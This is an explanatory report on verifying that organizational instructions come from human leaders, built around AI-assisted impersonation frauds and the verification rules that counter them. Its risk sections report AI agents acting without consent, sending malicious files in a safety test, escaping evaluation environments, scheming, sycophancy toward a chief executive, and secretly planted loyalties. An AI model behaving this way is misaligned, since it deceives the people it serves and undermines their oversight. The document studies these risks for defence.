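# Verifying That an Organization's Instructions Come From Its Human Leaders and Not From an AI

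## What makes an instruction genuine, and how an AI could stand in for a leader

Most people in companies and public agencies take orders from leaders they seldom meet. A chief executive's or minister's decisions reach them by email, chat, telephone or video meeting. AI systems can now write in a leader's style, speak in a leader's voice and operate a leader's accounts, so such a message is weaker evidence than it once was that the leader authorized it. Verification means checking whether a *leadership instruction*, a message that directs staff or systems to act on the authority of a named leader, really carries that authority.

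Suppose a finance officer receives an emailed order, in her chief executive's name, to pay €2 million to a new supplier before the end of the day. Whether she should treat it as genuine depends on four questions, and answering yes to one does not settle the others.

The officer will probably think first of *origin*, meaning whether the named leader sent the instruction. *Authentication* means establishing that a message or session belongs to the person or system it names. Passwords, security keys and sender checks on email all serve this purpose. She can also make an *out-of-band check* by confirming the instruction over a channel separate from the one it arrived on. If she rings the chief executive at a number already on file, her check is a *callback*. Ringing a number printed in the email would prove nothing, since whoever wrote the email chose the number.

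*Integrity* means that the message has not been changed. For example, the chief executive may have ordered a payment of €2 million, but someone then changed the account number. A *digital signature* guards against this because it is a code computed from the message and a secret key, and it stops matching if anyone alters even one digit.

*Mandate* concerns whether the leader is allowed to give an order, not whether the order is forged. A firm's rules might let the chief executive commit up to €500,000 alone and require a board resolution for anything larger. They might also require *dual approval*, under which two people must separately approve an action before it happens. So the officer sometimes ought to refuse an order even when it comes from the right person, word for word.

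The last condition is *decision*, meaning that the leader decided what the instruction says. A chief executive who signs whatever his software puts in front of him has sent the message without deciding what it says, even though it may arrive intact and lie within his powers. The message itself would look the same if he had thought about it for a week.

### Four routes to a false instruction

Thieves have long relied on imitation. The officer's email may come from a lookalike address, or from the chief executive's real mailbox after a thief has broken into it. Fraud in which a forged or hijacked business message gets staff to send money or data is called *business email compromise*. AI gives thieves more ways to imitate people. A *deepfake* is audio, video or an image made by AI to pass as a real person, and a *voice clone* is a deepfake of one person's voice, usually made from recordings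 of that person. Faking text takes even less effort. SecureWorld's *FBI: AI-Enabled Fraud Topped $893M in 2025* describes attackers who use chat tools to write emails in the tone and vocabulary of a particular firm's executives, with the right background detail. The thefts at the engineering firm Arup and the Italian private bank Fideuram both relied on this kind of imitation. Imitation disguises a message's origin but doesn't affect its integrity, because the message arrives exactly as the forger wrote it.

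In alteration, the leader does send an instruction, but someone changes it before it arrives, typically by swapping the bank details. An AI assistant that summarizes or forwards a leader's mail could do similar damage by accident, for instance by dropping a condition. When an officer calls the chief executive back to confirm a payment, she has to read him the amount and the account number. If she asks only whether he ordered a payment to the new supplier, he will truthfully say yes, even though the details have been changed.

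An AI agent can stand in for a leader in a new way, by using the leader's own account. An *AI agent* is an AI system that takes actions, such as sending messages or making payments, with little or no step-by-step direction. An agent with access to the chief executive's mailbox can send the €2 million order while he is asleep, and the order will pass every sender check because it comes from the right address. Hindustan Times' *ChatGPT allegedly sends email to FBI without user's consent, sparking outrage online* (2026) reports one user's claim that an agent sent a message to the FBI from the user's Gmail account, but the only evidence is that user's word. Tests give stronger reason for concern. Agents have used false identities in them, and one agent sent malicious files to real people during a trial by the UK's AI Security Institute, according to Human Resources Director's *AI agent sent malicious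 files to real people during safety test* (2026).

In this case authentication correctly tells the officer that the instruction came from the chief executive's account, but he did not send it. Miriam Vogel, who heads EqualAI, argues that agents need permission rules before they act (Vogel (2026), in *EqualAI CEO: Your AI assistant is acting in your name*). One way to let recipients check such rules is a *delegation credential*, a signed record of what an agent may do, for whom and until when. With one, the officer could tell that this agent may settle invoices up to €10,000 but may not order a payment of €2 million.

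An instruction from the real leader can also be false, if he is passing on an AI's decision or acting on untrue information. IBTimes UK's *'ChatGPT Told Him Who To Hire And Fire'* (2026) describes a boss whose staff found his AI chats through shared accounts. Such advice may also be biased. *Loyalty Capture* (2026) uses the term *structural sycophancy* for a model's tendency to favor the person it reports to. In its 5,757 trials, eight frontier models recommended investments for a fictional company. Their recommendations leaned toward the chief executive's personal interests, although nobody had instructed them to favor him. These results aren't evidence that an AI is seeking power for itself, but they do mean that a chief executive who forwards such a recommendation may be giving the firm advice that looks neutral and serves his private interests.

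Only asking whether the leader actually made the decision can expose this last route, and the answer is a matter of degree. Leaders have always relied on briefings written by other people. A chief executive who reads an AI's recommendation, disputes half of it and accepts the rest has made a decision, unlike one who forwards it unread. One who chooses carefully based on invented sales figures falls somewhere in between.

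| Route | Origin: did the leader send it? | Integrity: is it unchanged? | Mandate: may the leader order it? | Decision: did the leader decide it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of the leader | No | Yes | Usually yes | No |
| Alteration on the way | Yes | No | Usually yes | Not in this form |
| AI agent on the leader's real account | No, though the account is his | Yes | Usually yes | No, unless he delegated it |
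| Real leader relays an AI's choice or acts on false information | Yes | Yes | Usually yes | In name only, or on false grounds |

The mandate column is the same in every row because a sensible forger asks for something the leader has the authority to order. Checking mandate will therefore seldom reveal a false instruction. It is still worth doing, because a firm limit on what one leader can order alone limits the damage from a false instruction by any route, and staff can apply that limit without settling who sent the message.

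### Why some researchers expect more than theft

In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar examine how a small group could use AI to seize a state. One way is through hidden loyalties, where an AI system appears to serve its institution but works for someone else, as a human spy does. They worry most about the head of a leading AI company, who could have his AI workforce make the next generation of systems secretly loyal to him. Each generation would pass the loyalty on to the next, and it would eventually reach systems bought by governments and armies. Human staff can refuse an illegal order, and replacing them with such systems would remove that check. This scenario has a person at the top, but they add that systems with hidden aims of their own might help a coup succeed and then take power themselves. The danger depends on AI much more advanced than that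 of April 2025, when they judged that it would be very difficult to plant a loyalty in a prominent system unnoticed. Since then, Lamerton and Roger's *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) has demonstrated hidden loyalties in small models built for research. In an ordinary organization, the weak point would be the leader's own AI assistant, which drafts his messages, sends some of them and advises him on the rest.

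Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose control without any plot to take it from them. Firms that keep strict human oversight, they argue, will lose ground to firms that let AI systems choose investments and allocate resources, so every firm has a reason to hand over a little more. Governments would face the same pressure. Politicians would keep their formal authority but lose influence as they turned to AI systems for advice on what laws to pass, how to draft them and even what the existing law is. This forecast is about whole economies and states, and it rests more on incentives than on measurement. The paper itself proposes starting to track the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems primarily make. Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) offer some support for the argument within single organizations. For *Signals in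 the Noise*, they interviewed 14 specialists about detecting AI systems outside human control. They conclude that as agents prove useful, operators review their output less critically and gradually transfer decisions they never intended to give away. This conclusion rests on expert judgment, and nobody has yet measured the rate at which this transfer happens.

### What has happened so far

People committed the documented thefts, using AI as a tool. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) put losses to business email compromise at $3 billion in 2025. Infosecurity Magazine's *Over $17bn Lost to Cyber Fraud in the Last Year, Warns FBI* reports 22,364 complaints about AI-enabled fraud of all kinds, with losses of nearly $893 million. The two totals may overlap, and neither includes losses that victims didn't report.

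As of early December 2026, no case of an AI secretly leading an organization is publicly known. The closest thing to a census of agents that overstepped their limits is *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (Bouke, 2026), which audits 22 incidents from January 2025 to September 2026. Only one happened in ordinary deployment. Twelve happened in evaluations and six in developers' internal tests, and in the other three an agent got out of a training or evaluation environment and onto public services. The largest involved about 1,200 agents on an improvised message channel, some 700 of which took part in an intrusion into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. None of the 22 involved an AI directing an organization in its leader's place. Bollinger and colleagues, who model an AI that drifts beyond its mandate inside an institution, likewise write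 of real-world incidents that "none have been confirmed."

Reports from ordinary users are far more numerous but less rigorous. Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026), cited by Bollinger and colleagues, counted 698 credible incidents related to scheming, the covert pursuit of goals at odds with what people want from the system, in *Scheming in the wild*. The incidents date from October 2025 to March 2026 and come from more than 183,000 transcripts that users had shared. OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026) lists over 300 incidents for July 2026 alone, nearly double the figure for June. In these cases, AI systems lied to users, ignored instructions or escaped a user's control. The reports show that the behavior occurs outside laboratories, but not that any system has used it to run a firm.

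When an AI does manage a business, its backers have said so openly. *This Startup Wants to Buy a Company* (Gil, 2026) reports that the startup Skyfall AI plans to buy a small online business for up to $1 million and let its AI run much of it. In a San Francisco shop, the research startup Andon Labs had a version of the AI model Claude manage human workers. *What Happens When AI is in Charge?* (Employment Practices Solutions, 2026) reports that Claude fired one of them for being late to 17 of 23 shifts, and that it was slow to do so because the employee handbook had dropped out of its working memory.

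No secret case has been found, but how reassuring that should be is debatable. Bouke included only incidents with a primary source, such as a report by the developer or a regulator, and an organization under covert AI leadership would be unlikely to write one. Disclosure also lags. An OpenAI agent reached an Australian government statistics portal on June 18, 2026, and the public learned of it on September 24. On the other hand, clumsy attempts should outnumber successful ones and leave witnesses, such as a baffled employee and a leader who denies having given the order. No such story has surfaced either. Covert takeovers are therefore probably not common today, though some may have occurred.

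### How far fraud is a guide

There is no AI takeover to study, so the lessons have to come from fraud, and some of them transfer well. The finance officer cannot observe what her chief executive wants, so she relies on signals such as an address, a voice, a face or a turn of phrase. She will obey whoever can produce those signals, whether it is a gang or a piece of software. Calling back on a number on file works against both, as long as the chief executive himself answers.

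A thief impersonating a chief executive needs only one payment. It is usually large and urgent, and the fraud is soon exposed because the money is missing and the real chief executive denies requesting it. An AI that held a leader's authority for a year would need to issue hundreds of instructions, most of them routine, such as renewing a contract, moving a manager or raising a budget line. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* argues that loss of control is more likely to emerge gradually than all at once. Bollinger and colleagues imagine a defense ministry whose AI logistics system reroutes supplies and makes purchases that depart from what commanders intended. Its explanations satisfy its immediate overseers for six months, and the ministry discovers the problem only when forward positions run short in combat. The ministry gave the system its access and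 knows it placed the orders. The difficulty is noticing that the orders no longer reflect what the commanders want.

The need for many instructions can help the defender or make no difference. If a check has a chance *d* of catching each false instruction, independently of the others, the chance that all *n* get through is (1 − *d*)ⁿ. When *d* is 5 percent, a thief's single instruction gets through 95 percent of the time, but a run of 100 goes unnoticed less than 1 percent of the time. Ordinary-looking instructions attract less scrutiny, however, and if *d* falls to 0.1 percent, the same run goes unnoticed about 90 percent of the time. The assumption of independence can also fail. If every instruction comes from the leader's real account and the check tests only the account, *d* is zero for all of them.

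Fraud figures do not give the *base rate* either, the share of all instructions that are false. A bank can estimate this share for payment fraud from past losses, but there are no confirmed cases of an AI deciding an instruction in a leader's place. An organization whose check raises an alarm therefore has no sound way to estimate how likely the alarm is to be correct.

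## What known impersonation cases show about checks

Impersonation frauds are the best available record of what people do when they receive a fake instruction from a leader. Press reports and court papers often show what the recipient checked, what they took on trust and how the fraud was discovered. But the known cases are a skewed sample, because firms like to describe the frauds they stopped, large losses mostly become public through police, prosecutors or leaks, and many cases of both kinds probably stay private. The cases can therefore show how a check works or fails, but they can't be used to estimate how often.

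### A British energy firm and a refund that never came

In March 2019 the chief executive of a British energy company took a phone call from someone who sounded like the head of its German parent company. The caller asked for an urgent transfer to a supplier in Hungary and promised that the parent would refund it. The chief executive sent about €220,000. According to Trend Micro's *Unusual CEO Fraud via Deepfake Audio Steals US$243,000 From UK Company*, which summarizes a Wall Street Journal report, thieves had imitated the German executive's voice with AI software.

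A parent company can reasonably ask a subsidiary to pay a supplier, and he recognized the voice. As far as the account shows, he checked nothing else before paying.

The thieves called again, told him the refund had gone through and asked for a second payment. He could check the firm's account for the refund without relying on the caller. It hadn't appeared, and he refused. By the third call, which came from an Austrian number, he was suspicious. The first payment had meanwhile moved on to Mexico and then to other places, and there is no sign that it was ever returned.

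He therefore stopped the second payment without having to judge the voice. The thieves had made a claim about the firm's bank balance, which they did not control. But he could only test the claim after the first payment had gone. The same check would not work on a promise of a future refund, because the recipient would have nothing to look up.

### Arup's video meeting

By 2024 thieves could fake a whole video meeting. Early that year an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, the London design and engineering firm, received an email that he suspected was fraudulent. He then joined a video call with people who appeared to be the firm's chief financial officer and several colleagues, which overcame his doubts. The Hong Kong police concluded that everyone else on the call was a deepfake built from recordings of online conferences and company meetings, according to PYMNTS's *AI Fraud Now Fakes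 the Whole Meeting*.

An Arup employee sent HK$200 million, about $25.6 million, in 15 transfers. The fraud came out when he contacted head office in Britain, where executives had not authorized the transfers and did not know about the video conference. *A deepfake 'CFO' tricked the British design firm* (Prakash, 2024) reports that about a week passed between the first contact and the start of the firm's own inquiries. Arup told Prakash that the thieves had not compromised any of its internal systems. In May 2024 the police were still investigating, and no recovery of the money was publicly known.

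PYMNTS concludes that the employee did everything a cautious person might reasonably do, which seems too generous. Moving from email to video must have felt like consulting a second source, but the people who sent the email had also arranged the meeting. He later contacted head office, a real out-of-band check that exposed the fraud. He could have made that check with one phone call before the first transfer.

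Once the employee believed the meeting was real, he had no more reason to doubt the tenth transfer than the first, so the 15 transfers, averaging a little over HK$13 million, weren't independent chances to catch the fraud. Splitting a payment into many parts gives an organization new chances only if someone new checks the later parts or a rule applies to the running total.

### Fideuram's genuine order

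The theft from Fideuram, the private banking arm of the Italian group Intesa Sanpaolo, is harder to guard against because the order that moved the money was real. It began on February 23, 2026, when Fideuram's chairman, Paolo Molesini, received a WhatsApp message in the name of Carlo Messina, the group's chief executive. Williams (2026), in *Stealing 100 million with a Whatsapp*, follows the account in a Milan court's seizure decree. The sender asked for help with the urgent purchase of a foreign bank and said the deal had to stay secret and go through Fideuram to prevent leaks.

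Molesini noticed that the message came from a different number than the one he had for Messina, but its familiar tone and references persuaded him anyway. The request also made commercial sense. According to Il Post's *La truffa da 36 milioni alla banca Fideuram* (2026), which draws on the newspaper Corriere della Sera, the false Messina said technical problems kept Intesa from acting directly. The article describes a sum near €100 million as normal for such a deal and well within reach of a bank that manages €450 billion.

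A man then phoned, claiming to be a senior partner at A&O Shearman, an international law firm. Molesini knew the real partner and thought he recognized the voice. The thieves had cloned it with AI, according to sources quoted in Reuters' *AI messaging scam costs Italy's top bank Intesa millions, sources say* (2026). The impostor asked for a confidentiality agreement and sent a power of attorney that seemed to bear the signatures of Intesa's top managers. He then sent eleven payment instructions on the law firm's letterhead.

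Fideuram's head of finance and treasury had to carry out the transfers, so the thieves prepared him too. Someone posing as the company's chief executive told him on WhatsApp that Molesini would soon contact him about urgent and confidential payments. When Molesini did, the treasury head took this as confirmation. The first €4.98 million left the same day for a company's account at Banco BPI in Portugal. Six more transfers went to other Portuguese companies on February 24, and four totaling €42.565 million went to an account at the Bank of China in Hong Kong on February 25. Altogether Fideuram sent €95.18 million in three days.

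From the treasury head's position, most of the four questions had good answers. Molesini had sent the instruction, it arrived as he gave it, and he was the bank's chairman. The published accounts don't establish whether the bank's rules let a chairman order such transfers. A callback would have made things worse, because Molesini would have answered at his usual number, in his own voice, and confirmed every detail. But he gave the order because he had been deceived. To discover this, the treasury head would have had to ask who had made the request to Molesini, and then contact the real Messina.

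Involving two senior people should have given some of the protection of dual approval. Suppose each of two people would miss a false order 20 percent of the time. If they judge independently, both miss it 4 percent of the time. If the same story deceives both, the figure can rise to 20 percent, at which point the second person adds no protection. The thieves at Fideuram made sure the two men heard matching stories before they spoke to each other.

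Accounts differ on who noticed the fraud first. Reuters' sources say Fideuram quickly detected irregularities and alerted banks and authorities abroad. According to the decree, as Williams reports it, Banco BPI warned Fideuram on February 25 that the transactions looked suspicious, and Fideuram's internal checks followed. If the decree is right, the fraud was caught by people outside the secret deal who had seen only the payments and had not heard the voices.

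The accounts differ on the money as well. Reuters' sources put the recovered sum at about €53 million and the missing sum at some €36 million, which together are about €6 million short of the total. According to the decree, whose figures do add up to the total, Fideuram got back the €42.565 million sent to Hong Kong, authorities froze €13.1 million at Banco BPI, and about €39.5 million vanished, some of it into cryptocurrency. Molesini resigned in March, citing personal reasons. Neither he nor any other Fideuram executive is under investigation, according to Reuters.

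La Stampa's *Banche, truffa con l'Ai* lists Banca Ifis and a cooperative bank as victims alongside Fideuram. Il Giornale's *Con Whatsapp e l’IA truffate tre banche* (2026) puts the other two cases at €24 million and €2 million.

Of the frauds described here, Fideuram most closely resembles a leader relaying an AI's choice. An AI assistant could get the same result by giving a chairman a false account of a deal, without impersonating anyone to the finance department. The chairman would issue the order himself and defend it if anyone called to check.

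### Fake executives backed by fake lawyers

On November 5, 2026, federal prosecutors in Manhattan announced charges against three men for an alleged worldwide version of this scheme. The men were awaiting extradition from Europe, and the following account consists of allegations that no court has tested.

The scheme ran from July 2024 to February 2026 and took more than $129 million, according to ABC News' *Trio used AI to impersonate corporate execs* (2026). It usually began with an email, supposedly from the chief executive, asking someone in a company's accounting department for help with a confidential transaction. According to Edelson's *Fake CEOs, stolen millions* (2026), the first messages sometimes came through electronic signature services such as DocuSign, which would have made the request look like ordinary deal paperwork. The men then followed up with a phone or video call, using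 AI to mimic the chief executive's voice and sometimes his face.

The false chief executive then told the employee to contact a lawyer at a well-known international firm. The lawyer, another impostor, supplied the account details. One of the defendants played most of the lawyers and kept a handwritten script titled "Lawyer Call." *Three charged after impersonating CEOs and attorneys* (Woollacott, 2026) describes the script as designed to persuade victims not to discuss the matter with colleagues.

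How much of this depended on AI is unclear. Bot Mutiny's *Three Men Charged With Using AI to Impersonate CEOs and Lawyers* (2026) notes that the Justice Department's release attributes the imitations to "super intelligence" and names no tools. An employee who had never met the lawyer couldn't compare the caller's voice with his, so a confident man with a script could impersonate him without any software. Fideuram's chairman did know his lawyer, which gave an impersonator a reason to clone the lawyer's voice.

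Prosecutors list losses for six victims, including two hospital systems, a Rhode Island bank and a British financial technology company that lost $11.6 million. The six losses total about $31.9 million, an average of $5.3 million. The men targeted thousands of companies, according to ABC News' *3 charged in scheme to use AI to impersonate CEOs and attorneys* (2026), an Associated Press report. If the six losses are typical, about 24 companies account for the full $129 million, which is around 1 percent of the companies targeted, or less. This estimate is rough, since prosecutors may have picked out the larger losses and many targets may have ignored an email. Still, it suggests that such a gang can fail with nearly every target and make millions of dollars. A company's record of turning away crude attempts is therefore weak evidence that its staff would catch a convincing one.

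Nobody has reported a significant recovery. The men allegedly converted the money into cryptocurrency and shared it out.

### Attempts that somebody stopped

In one attempt described in the indictment, an employee of a large New York investment firm received a message in October 2024, in the chief executive's name, about a deal that required a nondisclosure agreement. The message directed the employee to a lawyer, and the employee then authorized a $2.85 million transfer. Edelson reports that the firm's operations department stopped the payment at the last moment. The false chief executive and lawyer had targeted the employee who could authorize the transfer, but presumably not the people who processed it.

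The carmaker Ferrari stopped an attempt much earlier, in July 2024. An executive received messages from an unfamiliar number about a confidential acquisition, much as at Fideuram. Then came a call from someone who sounded like the chief executive, Benedetto Vigna, with the same southern Italian accent. The executive asked a question that only Vigna could answer. The caller hung up, and Ferrari lost nothing. Bloomberg, which broke the story, reported that the executive had asked for the title of a book Vigna had recommended a few days before.

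A personal question can expose an impersonator whose voice sounds right. Thieves can build a voice clone from interviews and speeches, but those are unlikely to include a book recommendation made privately between two colleagues. The question would be much weaker against an AI agent with access to Vigna's mailbox if he had mentioned the book in an email. It also wouldn't have helped at Fideuram once the order had reached the treasury head, because the real Molesini could have answered any question about himself.

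In 2024, dozens of employees at Wiz, a cloud security company, received a voice message that seemed to come from the chief executive, Assaf Rappaport, and tried to get their login credentials. Rappaport told a TechCrunch conference that October that the attack failed because the thieves had trained the clone on one of his public talks, and he sounds different on stage because public speaking makes him anxious. His staff knew his everyday voice and noticed the difference. This was partly luck, because recordings of ordinary meetings would have given the thieves better material, and the Arup thieves had some of those. Wiz's staff also had a reason to refuse even if the voice had convinced them, since a chief executive has no legitimate reason to ask for anyone's password.

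An impersonation attempt also failed at the advertising group WPP. The Guardian reported in May 2024 that fraudsters had opened a WhatsApp account with a photograph of the chief executive, Mark Read, and used it to arrange a Microsoft Teams meeting, where they used a voice clone and YouTube footage. They asked an agency head to set up a new business, hoping to obtain money and personal details. WPP credited the vigilance of its staff, which may be fair, but other companies can't copy vigilance the way they can copy Ferrari's question.

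### Ministers and White House staff

Impostors have used officials' names to reach people outside the official's organization, who may have no directory for looking up the official's number and no finance department to check a payment. In early 2025, fraudsters in Italy called wealthy businesspeople in the name of the defence minister, Guido Crosetto, asking for money to free kidnapped journalists and promising that the Bank of Italy would repay it. The businessman Massimo Moratti sent nearly €1 million to an account abroad after hearing an AI imitation of the minister's voice. The authorities later recovered the money, Reuters reports. Crosetto has said he learned of the scheme when businesspeople contacted him about it.

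Asking whether the minister had the authority to make this request would have helped here. A defence minister has no power to order a private citizen to pay a ransom, and a state that wanted to pay one would hardly need to borrow from a businessman. The impersonators presented this odd request as an appeal to patriotism, and the secrecy seemed natural because people expect hostage negotiations to be confidential.

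In May 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that someone was impersonating Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, in messages and calls to senators, governors and business executives. Some of them heard a voice that sounded like hers. Wiles told associates that someone had accessed the contacts on her personal phone, which would explain how the impostor knew whom to call. One request was for a list of people who might receive presidential pardons. Recipients became suspicious because the messages did not come from her number, and because the impostor asked questions about President Trump that Wiles could have answered herself. A gap in knowledge also exposed the impostor at Ferrari, but in that case someone had to set a test to reveal it.

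Two months later the Washington Post reported on a State Department cable about someone impersonating Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state. In mid-June the impostor had opened an account on the messaging app Signal under the display name "Marco.Rubio@state.gov" and contacted three foreign ministers, a US governor and a member of Congress, at least two of whom received voicemails. Signal users can choose any display name, so one that looks like an official address is not evidence of who sent a message. US officials described the attempts as unsuccessful.

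Moratti's money came back because banks keep records and can freeze accounts, but there is no similar way to recover information once someone has shared it. If a foreign minister had told Rubio's impersonator something in confidence, no institution like Banco BPI would have noticed, and Rubio might not have heard about it for months, if ever. An organization that checks only payments therefore fails to check the instructions whose damage is hardest to undo, such as requests for confidential information.

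### What the FBI's totals miss

The FBI's 2025 total for AI-enabled fraud, given earlier, averages about $40,000 a complaint. Fideuram lost more than 2,000 times that, so we can learn little from the total about frauds as large as the cases here. The total also includes scams on private individuals, not only companies.

PYMNTS cites an estimate by congressional researchers that fewer than 5 percent of voice-clone victims report their losses. The estimate covers voice-clone victims in general, so it isn't a sound basis for calculating unreported corporate losses. A company with auditors and an insurer can't easily hide a loss of several million dollars from everyone, though it may well hide it from the public. Fideuram's loss became public seven months after the transfers.

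Some victims also can't tell whether AI was involved, because a well-written email doesn't show who or what wrote it. Their complaints may then be counted in the total for business email compromise but not in the total for AI.

The most serious gap for someone designing checks is that the FBI counts complaints rather than attempts, so its totals don't show how many false instructions staff refused or which check led them to refuse. The totals also leave out cases like that of the Rubio impersonator, who took no money. PYMNTS's research arm found that 58 percent of companies with annual revenue above $1 billion had encountered AI-generated documents or deepfake-related attacks in the past year, 11 percentage points more than among smaller firms. Most of those encounters may have had no effect.

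### The second voice and the secret

In the largest of these thefts, someone confirmed the false instruction before the victim paid. At Arup, the confirmation came from several people on a video call who appeared to be colleagues. Fideuram's chairman heard from a lawyer he knew, and its head of treasury heard first from a false chief executive and then from the real chairman. In the US case, prosecutors describe a lawyer waiting for each employee's call. The British energy firm was an exception because it paid after hearing from only one voice, but the sum was far smaller.

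People find a second voice persuasive because they know that two separate sources are seldom both wrong. Suppose a finance officer thinks an order is as likely to be false as genuine. She expects a lawyer to call in about 90 percent of genuine deals and assumes that a fraudster would produce a lawyer 10 percent of the time. When the lawyer calls, her estimate of the chance of fraud falls from 50 percent to 10 percent. But if this gang always supplies a lawyer, the true figure after the call is about 53 percent. The numbers are invented, but Arup's employee made the same error. A second source adds little assurance if the sender of the instruction chose it, and this applies to a person named in the instruction as much as to a phone number printed in it.

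The US scheme made this easy to miss because the employee contacted the lawyer, and making a call feels like checking. But the false chief executive had told the employee whom to call, so the call reached another member of the gang.

Impersonators demand secrecy to keep victims from checking a false confirmation independently. The false Messina warned of leaks, the New York employee's message mentioned a nondisclosure agreement, and the "Lawyer Call" script, according to Woollacott, steered victims away from their colleagues. Il Post reports that the first message in the Hong Kong case concerned a confidential transaction too. Secrecy also seems to explain oddities such as an unfamiliar number, a private messaging app or an order that skips the usual people.

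The method is older than voice cloning. AI has made the voices better, but impostors still tell much the same story. Williams describes a ring whose members posed as business executives and got employees to wire money for "secret" corporate takeovers. A US court sentenced one of them to 43 months in prison in 2018.

Staff can't treat every demand for secrecy as proof of fraud, because real acquisitions are kept secret for good reasons. But a real acquisition rarely requires one employee to move millions without telling anyone else in the company. A chief executive who wants to keep a deal quiet can still let the employee confirm it with one person the company has cleared in advance. A fraudster can't allow this, so the answer helps the employee judge whether the request is real.

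The table applies the four questions to each case. Fideuram has two rows because the message to the chairman and the chairman's order fail on different questions. "Plausibly" under mandate means that the named leader might make that kind of request, whatever the organization's exact rules.

| Case | Origin | Integrity | Mandate | Decision | What exposed or stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK energy firm, 2019 | No | Yes | Plausibly | No | The promised refund had not arrived |
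| Arup, 2024 | No | Yes | Plausibly | No | The employee contacted head office after paying |
| Fideuram, 2026: message to the chairman | No | Yes | Plausibly | No | Nothing, before the chairman acted on it |
| Fideuram, 2026: chairman's order to finance | Yes | Yes | Plausibly | On false grounds | A warning from a Portuguese bank, according to the court decree |
| US indictment, 2024–2026 (alleged) | No | Yes | Plausibly | No | Varied by victim; one firm's operations department stopped a transfer |
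| Ferrari, 2024 | No | Yes | Plausibly | No | A personal question |
| Wiz, 2024 | No | Yes | No, for a request for credentials | No | Staff knew the leader's everyday voice |
| WPP, 2024 | No | Yes | Plausibly | No | Staff vigilance, according to the company |
| False Italian defence minister, 2025 | No | Yes | No | No | Businesspeople contacted the real minister |
| False Susie Wiles, 2025 | No | Yes | Varied by request | No | Wrong number and questions she could have answered |
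| False Marco Rubio, 2025 | No | Yes | No power to give orders to foreign ministers | No | A State Department cable made the attempts known |

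## Deciding in advance which instructions must be checked and who may refuse them

At Arup and Fideuram, staff had to decide how much to check an order while impostors were pressing them to act. An organization can settle this beforehand by writing down which instructions staff must verify, how to verify them and who may delay them. Staff then check an instruction because of what it would do, even when a good forgery gives them no reason to be suspicious.

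### Sorting instructions by harm and reversibility

A firm does better to sort instructions by how much harm a false one would do, and whether the firm could still undo that harm by the time it found out. Sorting by the amount of money involved works less well because some of the most damaging instructions involve no payment.

Changed bank details are a good example. When a thief asks the accounts department to update a supplier's account number, no money moves that day. The firm learns of the fraud when the supplier complains about unpaid invoices, perhaps two months later. By then staff have sent the thief several payments, each with the proper approvals.

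A credential reset, such as a new password or a new phone for logging in, looks like routine technical support. If the firm grants a false request, whoever made it can send further instructions from the leader's real account, and those will pass every sender check. A firm can revoke access in a minute, but it can't retrieve files that somebody has already copied. A correction to a false public statement won't reach everyone who saw the statement, and investors may already have traded on it. Customers may install a software release on thousands of machines before the firm withdraws it. A dismissal is harder to reverse in practice than on paper, but it can nearly always wait a day while someone checks it.

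The table gives one way to divide these up, but the boundaries depend on the organization. A hospital, for instance, would put a change to standard drug doses in the critical class.

| Class | Typical instructions | What staff do |
|---|---|---|
| Routine | Meeting changes; orders from approved suppliers within budget | Act at once; auditors look at a sample later |
| Sensitive | Larger payments to known payees; dismissals; ordinary press statements; access to a limited set of files | Make one out-of-band check before acting |
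| Critical | Large payments to new payees; changed bank details; credential resets for leaders and administrators; broad grants of access; statements that could move a share price; software releases; any change to the checking rules | Make an out-of-band check and get dual approval, with a second approver whom the sender did not choose |

### What a check is worth

Checking everything would be expensive. Imagine a firm whose staff receive 20,000 consequential instructions a year in its leaders' names, of which 4 are false. The base rate is 1 in 5,000. Suppose that a check takes $20 of staff time and catches 90 percent of false instructions. On average, checking one instruction then prevents a loss of

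(4 ÷ 20,000) × 0.9 × *L* = 0.00018 × *L*

where *L* is what the firm would lose for good if the instruction were false. The check pays for itself when this comes to more than $20, so *L* has to be more than $20 ÷ 0.00018, or about $111,000. The yearly totals give the same answer. Checking all 20,000 instructions would cost $400,000 and catch 3.6 false ones on average, or about $111,000 for each one caught.

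The firm is invented, and the threshold depends heavily on the assumptions. With 40 false instructions a year instead of 4, it falls to about $11,000. If each check also causes $200 worth of delay, it rises above $1.2 million. A real firm can't be sure of its base rate, so it should try several values before choosing a threshold.

*L* can also differ from the sum written in the instruction. It excludes whatever the firm would get back from a payment. It includes, for a change of bank details, every payment that would go to the new account before anyone noticed. If a supplier bills $30,000 a month, each invoice is well below the threshold, but four misdirected invoices come to $120,000.

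### Limits that count the running total

A thief who learns that staff check payments above $111,000 will ask for several payments of $110,000. Arup's employee sent HK$200 million in 15 transfers. A *cumulative limit* counters this by applying the threshold to a running total, so a second payment of $110,000 triggers a check even though the first did not.

The firm has to decide which payments to add together and over what period, and Fideuram's transfers show how much this matters. The bank sent €4.98 million on the first day, about €47.6 million on the second and €42.565 million on the third. A daily limit of €50 million would have stopped none of it. A weekly limit of the same size would have stopped the transfers partway through the second day and held back everything that went to Hong Kong. A limit on each payee would have stopped less, because the thieves spread the Portuguese payments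 over several companies. It therefore makes sense to keep several totals, for instance by payee, by the leader who gave the order and by the deal the payments belong to. A patient thief could still stay below the limit on every total for months, but would steal much less.

The same idea applies to instructions that don't involve money. One request for a customer file may be routine, but forty in a week from the same leader's account amount to copying the database.

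### Urgency and secrecy as triggers

Impostors ask for speed and secrecy because both give staff a reason to skip checks. The firm's rule should therefore move an urgent or secret instruction up a class, so that it gets stricter checks.

Suppose that 5 percent of the illustrative firm's genuine instructions, or about 1,000, are both urgent and secret, and that all four false ones are too. About 1 in 250 urgent and secret instructions is then false, twenty times the overall rate, and the threshold for a worthwhile check falls from $111,000 to about $5,600. But more than 99 percent of these instructions are still genuine, so staff should check them rather than refuse them outright.

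The firm can name in advance the person who is cleared to confirm confidential deals, and it can keep someone on call at night.

Sometimes the sender openly asks the officer to skip the callback this once, for example because he is about to board a plane. He is in effect asking her to change the rules for a single payment, so she should treat the request itself as a critical instruction.

### Protecting the rules themselves

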